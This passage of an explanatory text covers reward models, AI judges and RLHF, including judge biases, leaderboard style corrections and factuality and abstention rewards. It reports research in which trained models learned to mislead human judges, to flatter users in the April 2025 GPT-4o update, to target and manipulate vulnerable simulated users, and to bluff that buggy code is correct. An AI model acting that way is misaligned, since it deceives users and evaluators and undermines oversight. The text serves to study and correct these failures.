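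Reward models have since improved at catching factual errors, though unevenly. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, in which one reply in four is right, so guessing scores 25 percent. The best reward model overall, a newer Skywork model, picked out the on-topic reply 98.4 percent of the time and the factually accurate one 84.6 percent of the time. The highest factuality score among the leading models was 87.2 percent. Malik and colleagues had two language models judge which replies were accurate and kept only the replies on which they agreed, so a reply with an error that both missed could count as correct.

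The largest recent comparison covers 21 AI judges, including some of the strongest models available in April 2026, and about 541,000 judgments. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, scored the judges on two kinds of label, among others. MT-Bench records which reply human experts preferred, and JudgeBench records which reply is objectively correct. Leaving out ties, the results for four of the judges were:

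| Judge | Released | Agreed with human preference | Agreed with correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 82.9% | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 96.4% |

In under two years the best judges became far better at recognising correct answers, while their agreement with human preference hardly changed. People disagree about which reply is better, which probably limits how closely any judge can match them. Agreement with human preference is a poor guide to whether a judge can spot a mistake. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro score almost the same on agreement but are 30 points apart on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges recognise correct answers. JudgeBench has only 350 items, all of them tasks with a known answer, such as mathematics and coding problems. A judge can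 often solve these itself, but it cannot work out in the same way how a shop's customers will respond to a price cut.

An automated judge can also be consistent and still biased. Norman and colleagues showed judges the same pairs of replies in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts each time they repeated a comparison, but their choices depended heavily on which reply came first. Qwen's choices split about 69 to 31 between the two positions, where an unbiased judge's would split 50 to 50. Judging each pair in both orders cancels much of this bias but doubles the number of comparisons.

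Evidence is mixed on whether judges favor longer replies. Using only one set of grading instructions, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a reply's extra length and its chance of winning (below 0.011 for every judge). *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested the bias more directly by padding replies with filler. Three judges, one of them a Llama model, favored the padded versions, Claude favored the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All of them preferred the longer reply when the shorter one was cut off. A developer therefore has to test the particular judge, because a bias that is absent on ordinary replies may appear once a model in training starts adding padding.

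Other surface features still sway judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 biases, including preferences for assertive wording and appeals to authority, and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained highly susceptible to several. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) built test items by adding invented citations and scholarly jargon to wrong answers, or by formatting them with equations and step headings while leaving the correct answers plain. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers simpler features, such as paragraph breaks, bold type and the exclamation mark in "Sure!".

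Some of these effects are small. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models favor the style of particular language models, but this explained about 1 percent of the variation in how they ranked replies on average, and 4 to 16 percent for individual language models. But when *EVALUESTEER* (2025) gave reward models a description of a user's values and stylistic preferences, the models consistently preferred a reply that matched the style over one that matched the values.

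### Style corrections on leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank models by users' votes, so they face the same problem. In August 2024 the team behind Chatbot Arena added a correction, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain. The Arena already fitted a Bradley-Terry model in which every AI model has one strength, β. The correction adds a term for style:

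P(A wins) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ · z).

Here z measures how the two replies differ in length and in their use of headings, bold type and lists, and γ is the weight voters appear to give those differences. For length, z is based on the difference in tokens divided by the two replies' total tokens, so a 20-token gap is 0.02 for replies of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for replies of 20 and 40. The regression assigns part of each win to style, so β should reflect the rest.

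Length mattered far more than formatting. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Scale AI, which sells training data, runs a similar leaderboard. Its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes corrections for length, formatting and loading time, since a slow reply may lose votes regardless of its content.

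The correction can go too far. Working through the shop's break-even sales makes a reply both longer and better, but the regression credits some of that reply's wins to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomized trials, in which length would vary independently of quality. The correction also covers only what a program can count. It doesn't adjust for a confident tone or agreement with the voter, so a model that gains votes in those ways keeps its ranking.

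### When raters notice errors

Raters do better when the error is easy to find. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes pairs of long factual replies in which researchers planted one to three mistakes, such as a wrong date or name, in one of the two replies. Human raters called 18 percent of the pairs a tie and picked the more accurate reply in 77 percent of the rest, so they chose correctly in about 63 percent of all ratings and wrongly in 19 percent. That is much better than chance, but a reward model trained on these choices would get about one wrong label for every three right ones.

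Expertise and time probably both help raters find factual errors. Hosking and colleagues had more of both than their crowd workers and found several times as many errors, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. Access to sources is of little use without time, as the crowd workers showed. Time also costs money, because a contractor who spends twenty minutes checking one pair produces far fewer labels than one who spends three.

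A cheaper remedy is to tell raters what to look for. Some of Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers went through the list of errors before giving an overall score, and their scores tracked nearly every kind of error more closely than the scores of workers who had not seen the list. This may be partly because the same person marked the errors and gave the score, and someone who has just ticked "factually incorrect" may hesitate to give a 5.

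Developers give AI judges rubrics, or lists of criteria for grading a reply. A rubric limits what the judge considers but does not settle how much each criterion counts. Feuer and colleagues tested judges whose rubric included correctness, and GPT-4o-mini still took off more for brevity than for falsehood. The criteria can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values for ones that might lead a judge to favor sycophantic replies, and the candidates they found included empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, which sound harmless. Judges with rubrics that stressed these values tended to reward agreement over correction, and a small model trained on their scores became slightly more sycophantic. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

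Rubrics work best when each item is something the judge can check. With an item like "the reply is supportive", the judge has to go by impression. If the item is "the reply gives the number of sales needed to keep the same profit, and the number is 1,500", the judge can catch the error in reply A however confident it sounds. Someone who understands margins has to write that item, and it applies only to this shop. It can test the arithmetic but not whether 1,500 customers will come.

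## What happens when a model is trained to win approval

Training a model on raters' grades reinforces anything that raises those grades. If raters slightly favor confident or flattering replies, this bias therefore matters much more once a developer trains on their grades, though it does little harm when they only grade a few replies.

Suppose an assistant answers half of its questions correctly. Raters approve 90 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones, so overall approval is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 65 percent. The assistant then learns to use firmer wording and a few invented figures in its wrong answers, and raters approve 70 percent of those. Overall approval rises to 80 percent, although the assistant is still wrong half the time. If its wrong answers had stayed as unconvincing as before, it would have had to answer 80 percent of the questions correctly to reach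 the same approval rate. A developer who sees only that rate can't tell whether the assistant has become more accurate or more convincing when wrong.

Polishing also reduces the reward for accuracy. Correcting a plain wrong answer raises its chance of approval by 50 percentage points, but correcting a polished one raises it by only 20. Approval becomes a less reliable sign of correctness, since the share of approved answers that are wrong rises from 31 to 44 percent.

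### How training widens a small bias

The policy that maximises the RLHF objective given earlier is known exactly:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to", π₀ is again the starting model and β the size of the fine for drifting from it. If one reply scores higher than another by some gap, training multiplies the odds of the first against the second by e^(gap/β).

In the example about how many items the shop owner must sell at $18, the confident wrong reply scored 0.3 above the hesitant correct one because contractors preferred it 57 percent of the time. If the starting model was equally likely to write either reply, then at β = 0.1 the trained model writes the wrong one about 20 times as often as the right one, or 95 percent of the time. At β = 0.05, it writes the wrong one about 400 times as often. Real training only approximates this solution, but it shifts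 the model in the same direction, so a mild preference among raters can lead the model to write the preferred reply almost every time.

The exponential also gives the highest scores far more influence than the average. Suppose honest replies all score 1, while nine in ten flattering replies score 0.5 and the tenth scores 2. Flattering replies have the lower average, 0.65. But if they made up half of the starting model's output, they would make up 85 percent of the trained model's output at β = 0.25, and nearly all of those would be replies that scored 2. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that sycophancy increases when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-scoring replies. The paper also measured how strongly reward models favored such replies, across several models and datasets, and this predicted the direction in which behavior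 changed during training. A developer could therefore check for sycophancy risk before training starts.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) applies this to human approval, which becomes a less accurate way to evaluate a model once the model has been trained to win it. Reinforcement learning researchers call the resulting behavior reward hacking, meaning that the policy raises its reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure.

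Wen and colleagues list some well-known cases. A model playing a boat game went round in circles, hitting the same target for points. A summariser trained on a word-overlap score wrote barely readable summaries. A model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange wrote longer and worse answers.

Flattery and false confidence are harder to catch than an unreadable summary, because they influence the person judging the output. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts sycophancy as a form of reward hacking and argues that larger models show more of it because they are better at inferring what a user believes, not because they know less.

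### Wrong answers that people approved

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF could produce errors that human readers miss, even when nobody intended to train a misleading model. They used two tasks with known answers.

QuALITY is a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. Each question came with the right answer and one tempting wrong answer, and the model chose one and argued for it. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage. APPS is a set of programming problems, each with 34 automatic tests on average. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests.

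The team trained with three rewards. For QuALITY, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on earlier arguments about the same kind of question, and a more general one on Chatbot Arena votes. For APPS, there were too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so a program received 1 if it passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This was meant to approximate the students' checking, since they had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The approximation was quite good. The reward's correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one student and another and 0.49 between the students and the full set of tests.

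Both models had about 7 billion parameters. For each task, people judged outputs for 250 questions from before and after RLHF without knowing which version they were reading. Correctness barely changed under any of the rewards, but the judgments did:

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved | Judgments that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
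| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The third column gives the false positive rate, which rose by 24.1 percentage points for the task-specific QuALITY reward and by 18.3 for APPS. After training with the task-specific reward, readers were mistaken more than half the time, even though the count treated "not sure" as a rejection.

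Carelessness doesn't explain the change. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for at least 71 percent of the judges under each reward. The APPS comparison is the least certain statistically, with only ten students and a p-value of 0.049.

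The judges' comments give some idea of how the outputs changed. The original QuALITY model also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsense, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments stuck to one side and its invented evidence was more convincing. One reader accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The programs became more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so the students relied more on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the official tests, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

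As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for correctness. Accuracy went up, and people's tendency to approve wrong outputs rose much less than under the other rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later read the code behind these experiments and reran part of them. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), they report that the QuALITY reward models were given only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, not the passage, so they could reward the right answer only by predicting it from how the argument sounded.

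The model in training also usually lacked the information it needed, because the code cut each passage to at most a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the original setup, the reward rose while accuracy slipped, as Wen and colleagues had found. But the trained model gave the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question, and argued for it.

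They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. This required longer inputs, so they switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and also had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose with the reward, from 49 percent to 72 percent, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52 percent to about 50 percent. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result may therefore depend on the model or prompt as well as on the missing text.

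The re-examination tested only the general reward model on QuALITY, and no people judged the new outputs. A model that is right 72 percent of the time could still have become better at defending its wrong answers, which would count as misleading people even though accuracy had improved.

Chandna and colleagues make milder criticisms of the APPS experiment and did no new training runs for it. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the model could write at most 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

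Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models are part of the design, since real judges also work with limited information and can't check a long article for every answer. This fairly describes many raters, but the paper never mentioned that the reward models lacked the passage, and it presented the setup as a standard RLHF pipeline. A developer building a reading assistant would treat the missing text as a bug and fix it.

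The human judgments are still valid, and so is a narrower conclusion about QuALITY. When the judge could not check an answer and the model usually could not work it out, training on the judge's scores made wrong answers more convincing. Supplying the passage removes that condition in a reading test, but the shop owner's question has no such fix because the missing information is how her customers will behave over the next six months. The APPS result has held up better, but it comes from ten students and one rather artificial reward.

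### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead, and point out that this has already happened in deployed products, though with feedback from users rather than paid raters. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

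The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favor agreeable replies.

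A small change in the mix could have a large effect. In an invented example, the primary signal lowers a flattering reply's score by 0.3 and the thumbs signal raises it by 0.5. If the thumbs signal has half the weight of the primary one, the flattering reply scores 0.05 lower than a reply without flattery. At 0.7 times the weight, it scores 0.05 higher. With β = 0.05, that shift multiplies the odds of flattery by more than seven.

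OpenAI's tests before launch mostly looked good. Its deployment checks did not test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small group of users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the model based on that trial, a decision it later called wrong. The trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just used in training. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well in such a trial.

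This is OpenAI's own early assessment. The company didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so how much that data contributed is unknown. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models with reinforcement learning, using feedback from simulated users as the reward. The settings were modeled on everyday uses of an assistant. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception to get good ratings.

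This happened even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to such tactics. The models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. The objective does not discourage this, because a model chooses its reply after reading the conversation and can therefore gain extra reward from a vulnerable user without losing any from the others.

Targeting also hides the problem from the developer. If 2 percent of users are affected and a developer reads 20 conversations at random, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of them involves an affected user. Average ratings won't reveal the manipulation either, because it raises them.

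The users were simulated, so it is unclear how many real people would react the same way. But the experiment shows that a model can learn these tactics from ratings alone. The harm can also occur without a vulnerable minority. In later work, satisfaction rose during training while the simulated users' utility fell.

### Judgments in plain language as a reward

A developer who distrusts user ratings could ask an AI judge directly whether an answer is correct. Rentschler and Roberts tested how well this works in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (January 2026). A model writes an answer, and a judge reads it along with a general question such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability the judge assigns to "Yes", so the method needs no answer key. With several questions or judges, the reward is a weighted sum of these logarithms.

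In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and judged its own answers. Its accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent and, over six runs, closely followed that of a model trained on the true answers. A judge without an answer key can evidently provide a good training signal here, probably because checking a solution to a simple math problem is easier than finding one.

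In one experiment, Rentschler and Roberts trained models on prompts that included the true answer, then tested them on prompts with a random wrong answer in its place. Models rewarded for correct answers, whether by an answer key or by a judge, tended to argue for whatever number the prompt contained. Another model was rewarded when the judge agreed that its reasoning led logically from the question to the answer. That model ignored the planted number and solved over 80 percent of the problems.

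Judgments also improved one measure of reading but worsened another. Rentschler and Roberts combined a reward for correct answers with a judgment of whether the passage supported the answer. Accuracy rose from 61.8 to 70.4 percent on a separate test of whether a model sticks to a passage that contradicts common knowledge, but average accuracy on the ordinary reading tasks fell from 62.1 to 57.0 percent.

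When Rentschler and Roberts continued the GSM8K run well past the point where accuracy levelled off, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic and had little connection to the problem. Some repeated the final answer many times, and others asserted that the only logical conclusion was that the answer was correct. The judge tended to answer yes to these solutions, much as some people agree with any statement in a questionnaire.

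Using the average score of four different judge models as the reward made the reward curve smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy found wording that most of the judges accepted. Stopping training early avoids the collapse, but a developer needs some known correct answers to tell when to stop.

Giving the judge a small number of correct answers helped. When Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer into the judge's prompt for 10 percent of the problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer run. With correct answers for only 1 percent, accuracy declined slightly.

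A few labels are enough because the logarithmic reward heavily penalizes a confident error. Suppose that, late in training, the judge gives a correct solution a 97 percent chance of being right and an empty but insistent one 99.9 percent. The empty solution earns about 0.03 more reward than the correct one on each unlabeled problem. On a labeled problem, where the judge has the true answer, the probability it gives to "Yes" for a wrong solution might drop to 1 percent, for a reward of −4.6. Even if only one problem in a hundred is labeled, the average loss is about 0.046, which is more than the gain.

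This arithmetic works only if the model could have solved the problem. If it could not, an honest wrong attempt fails the check just as badly as one that insists it is right, so the labels don't discourage bluffing, and bluffing still earns reward on every unlabeled problem. The model in this experiment could already solve nine in ten problems. Rentschler and Roberts did not test the repair on questions that a model usually gets wrong, or on advice.

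## Signals for factual correctness

In Rentschler and Roberts's work, a few known answers kept the judge from rewarding bluster. When a developer has an answer or a source for every question, the reward can come from comparing the reply with it, so a confident tone doesn't directly raise the reward. How well this works depends on how much of the reply the comparison covers.

### Exact answers and software tests

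The simplest checks are the verifiable rewards described earlier, which compare a final answer with a stored one or run tests on code. If the answer is a short phrase, a language model can judge whether it means the same as the stored answer. A failed test proves that the code is wrong, but code can still have bugs after passing any number of tests.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a model that has to say whether a program is correct, and how the model is affected by the fact that tests can prove a program wrong but can't prove it right. If the model reports a bug, it must supply an input on which the program fails, and a checker runs the program on that input. For example, one function in the paper's data should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression, a + (n − 1)d, but the buggy version computes a + (n − 2)d. For a progression that starts at 1 and rises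 by 2, the fifth term should be 9 and the buggy function returns 7, so the model earns the reward if it supplies this input. If the model instead declares the program correct, no test can confirm it, and a reward based on tests will reward the model for calling a buggy program correct whenever the tests miss the bug.

Let b be the reward for answering "correct", r the reward for a confirmed bug, and p the chance that the model's input exposes the bug in a faulty program. When a program is faulty, reporting the bug earns pr on average and calling the program "correct" earns b, so honesty earns more when pr/b is above 1. One coding model had a p of 0.735 before training. If both rewards are 1, that model earns an average of 0.735 by reporting a bug and 1 by calling the faulty program "correct". The reward for a confirmed bug would have to be more than about 1.36 times the reward for "correct"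 for honesty to earn more.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained small models on code, logic puzzles and grade-school math. For code, they left the tests out of the reward so that every buggy program stood in for one that the tests had missed. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in wholesale bluffing, but runs below 1 tended to unless the model got better at proving its case in time. On one set of logic puzzles with pr/b at 0.95, honesty dipped and then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent in all four runs with a real checker. Four more runs gave rewards at random, at the same average rate, and all four collapsed. In a related set of runs, a simple classifier could still read the right verdict from the collapsed model's internal activations, so the model had retained that information and learned to bluff.

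Increasing the reward for bug reports helps only up to a point. When pr/b was 3, both coding models labeled about half of the correct programs as buggy.

Rewards for exact answers don't seem to make a model more accurate in ordinary prose. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared two reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, with similar models that don't. In long factual replies, evidence supported 38.3 percent of the claims made by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and 51.4 percent of those made by Qwen 2.5 32B, its non-reasoning counterpart. The team suspects that reinforcement learning on math and code didn't give enough attention to factual accuracy.

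### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A long reply has no single correct answer to match, so researchers check its claims separately. In VeriScore, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues adapted, a language model first extracts the verifiable claims from the reply. The software then runs a web search for each claim, and a language model uses the results to label the claim supported or unsupported. The score, called precision, is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. The original software took about two minutes per reply. The team's parallel version took under five seconds, fast enough to use during training.

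The reply that cost the shop owner money makes three claims, all true, so its precision is 3/3, or 1.00. A fuller reply makes 20 claims, including the number of sales she needs to break even, and gets two minor ones wrong, so its precision is 18/20, or 0.90. Training on precision would therefore favor the first reply, even though it leaves out what she most needed to know.

The natural remedy is to count coverage as well. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as the share of all relevant, correct facts that appear in the answer, but nobody has a complete list of those facts for an open question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a substitute:

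reward = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W.

The second term increases with each additional supported claim, but by less each time. W is 1 if an AI judge prefers the reply to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise.

The extra 1 in the first denominator already reverses the ranking in the shop example, since the fuller reply scores 18/21, or 0.86, and the shorter one scores 3/4, or 0.75. But a reply with ten safe claims scores 10/11, or 0.91, which is higher than the fuller reply. With λ at 0.01 and natural logarithms, the ten safe claims still score higher, at 0.93 to 0.89. At λ = 0.1 the fuller reply scores slightly higher, at 1.152 to 1.149. In effect, λ, the weight on detail, sets how many errors the developer will accept in exchange for more information.

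The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with several versions of this reward and averaged the results over six sets of questions:

| Terms in the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per reply | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
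| Precision, judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

With precision and the judge, unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per reply, while supported claims rose. Precision alone led to irrelevant facts rather than too few facts in this experiment, although the team had seen replies shrink in other trials. Asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version of the model said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had no details of his work, then stated many correct facts about immigration law.

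The judge's impression, a plausibility signal, fixed this by keeping the claims relevant, while factual checking kept them true. AI models did all the measuring because checking one long reply by hand costs an estimated $4. Training and evaluation used different models as checkers, but both followed the VeriScore procedure, so some of the gain may be specific to that procedure.

### All-or-nothing scoring

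*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) drops partial credit. A verifier checks the whole reply against retrieved web pages. The reply scores 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

In theory, this favors short replies even more. If each claim independently has a 95 percent chance of being right, a reply with three claims has an 86 percent chance of containing no errors, while one with 20 claims has only a 36 percent chance. The penalty for drifting from the model's starting point keeps its replies from becoming too short. When the team set that penalty too low, the model learned to write short, uninformative replies.

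With a suitable penalty, the share of false claims in long replies by Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 61.9 to 37.5 percent. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after), so nearly all the claims it dropped were false. Its score on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares replies for general helpfulness, fell only slightly, from 54.7 to 53.9.

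A model trained on VeriScore's precision fell to 42.2 on the same test. Chen, Asai and colleagues blame partial credit, which a model can earn with vague or trivially true statements. However, they don't mention a relevance term when describing that model, and adding one had restored helpfulness in the Llama experiment, so the two methods may be closer than these figures suggest. After a third model was trained only on an AI judge's rating of overall quality, 65.4 percent of its claims were false, more than before.

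The all-or-nothing reward also gives "I don't know" a score of 1, since that answer contradicts nothing. On two sets of short questions, the average share of wrong answers fell from 60.6 to 27.6 percent. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, the model declined 55.2 percent of the questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent. When it had to answer every question, it did as well as before, so the training had not removed any knowledge.

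### Making "I don't know" worth saying

If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a model with a 5 percent chance of being right should guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave some. They proposed stating a confidence target t in each question, along with the scoring: 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. A model whose answer has probability q of being right can then expect

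q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if q is greater than t.

A target of 75 percent means a penalty of 3. The paper's text lists 2, but its formula gives 3. For a model that is 60 percent sure, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. At 80 percent, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so answering is better. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the expected scores would be 0.6 and 0.8, so answering would be better both times.

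Exams such as the SAT once deducted points for wrong answers, and researchers had already used such penalties to study hallucination. The new part of the proposal was to state the target openly and add it to the benchmarks developers already compete on. When the penalty is stated, a single model can adjust to it and do best under every scoring rule, whereas with a hidden penalty a cautious model does best under some rules and a bold one under others.

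Kalai and colleagues proposed this scoring for tests, and others have used the same kind as a reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50 percent confident. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents for each question. For comparison, they trained another copy with a reward that treated abstaining as an error.

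| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstaining counts as wrong | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstaining scores 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Giving abstentions a neutral score lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1 points. That is a net benefit unless a right answer does more than five times as much good as a wrong answer does harm. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5 percent of the time and was wrong on the rest, while the copy trained without a reward advantage for abstaining was wrong on nearly all of them.

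### One model, many confidence targets

A fixed penalty suits only one level of risk. Someone asking about a drug dose may want 99 percent confidence while the shop owner would accept 70, so a developer would need a separate model for each. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to train one model using the prompt wording that Kalai and colleagues had suggested, with a random confidence target for each question. The attempt failed, as the rates of refusal and error stayed about the same whatever target the prompt gave.

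*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traced much of the failure to a routine step in GRPO, the training algorithm. GRPO samples several answers to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of four answers are wrong and two are "I don't know". With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 0. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the adjusted rewards are −1, −1, 1 and 1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the adjusted rewards are the same. The size of the penalty affects the adjusted rewards only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and such groups were rare.

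He and colleagues therefore left out the division. But the penalty then grows without limit as the target approaches 100 percent, so a few questions with high targets could dominate training. They gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets during training, which reduces the influence of those questions without changing when answering is the better choice.

The resulting model was built on Qwen3-4B. On average over eight benchmarks, as the target rose from 10 to 90 percent, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 percent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent, which is still below the 90 percent target.

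The shortfall is largest on questions of pure recall. He and colleagues also tested a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. When it had to answer every question, the model got 8.3 percent right. When it could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell below the target by an average of 36.8 percentage points, compared with 37.2 for a model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. It scored better overall once penalties were counted, apparently because it answered fewer questions, but it was hardly better at picking the ones it knew. On AA-Omniscience, which covers knowledge in many fields, it got 20.0 percent right when forced to answer, and the average shortfall dropped from 26.5 points to 20.9. These models are small, and the strongest current systems may behave quite differently.

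Abstaining is also a crude way to express doubt. A model could instead state a probability, which needs a different scoring rule.

### What a factual check misses

Omissions are the most studied gap. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, had language models write a checklist for each question, setting out the points that a good answer should cover. They then trained Qwen3-4B with different rewards:

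| Reward | Replies with every claim supported | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Support, checklist and AI judge | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

The combined reward improved on the original model in both respects, but it kept less than a third of the gain in fully supported replies. Like software tests, a checklist also doesn't penalize a reply for leaving out a point that the checklist's author didn't think of.

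The conflict between support and coverage is milder when the developer holds all the relevant facts. *KuaFu* (2026) describes an industrial system that answers questions about long records of user behavior using a compressed version of them. Its reward compared answers with the full record and penalized both omissions and fabrications. Fabrication fell from 33.5 to 4.5 percent, while completeness stayed at about 91.5 percent. For most questions people ask an assistant, no such record exists.

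Retrieved documents may contain errors too, as Wei and colleagues note, and a claim-by-claim check will mark a popular misconception as supported if the pages it finds repeat it. When the search finds no support for a claim, VeriScore counts the claim against the reply, so a true but obscure fact lowers the score. The all-or-nothing reward penalizes only contradictions, so it doesn't penalize an invention that no retrieved page mentions. If an assistant made up a figure for the shop's own neighborhood, the figure would probably fail VeriScore's check and pass the all-or-nothing one.

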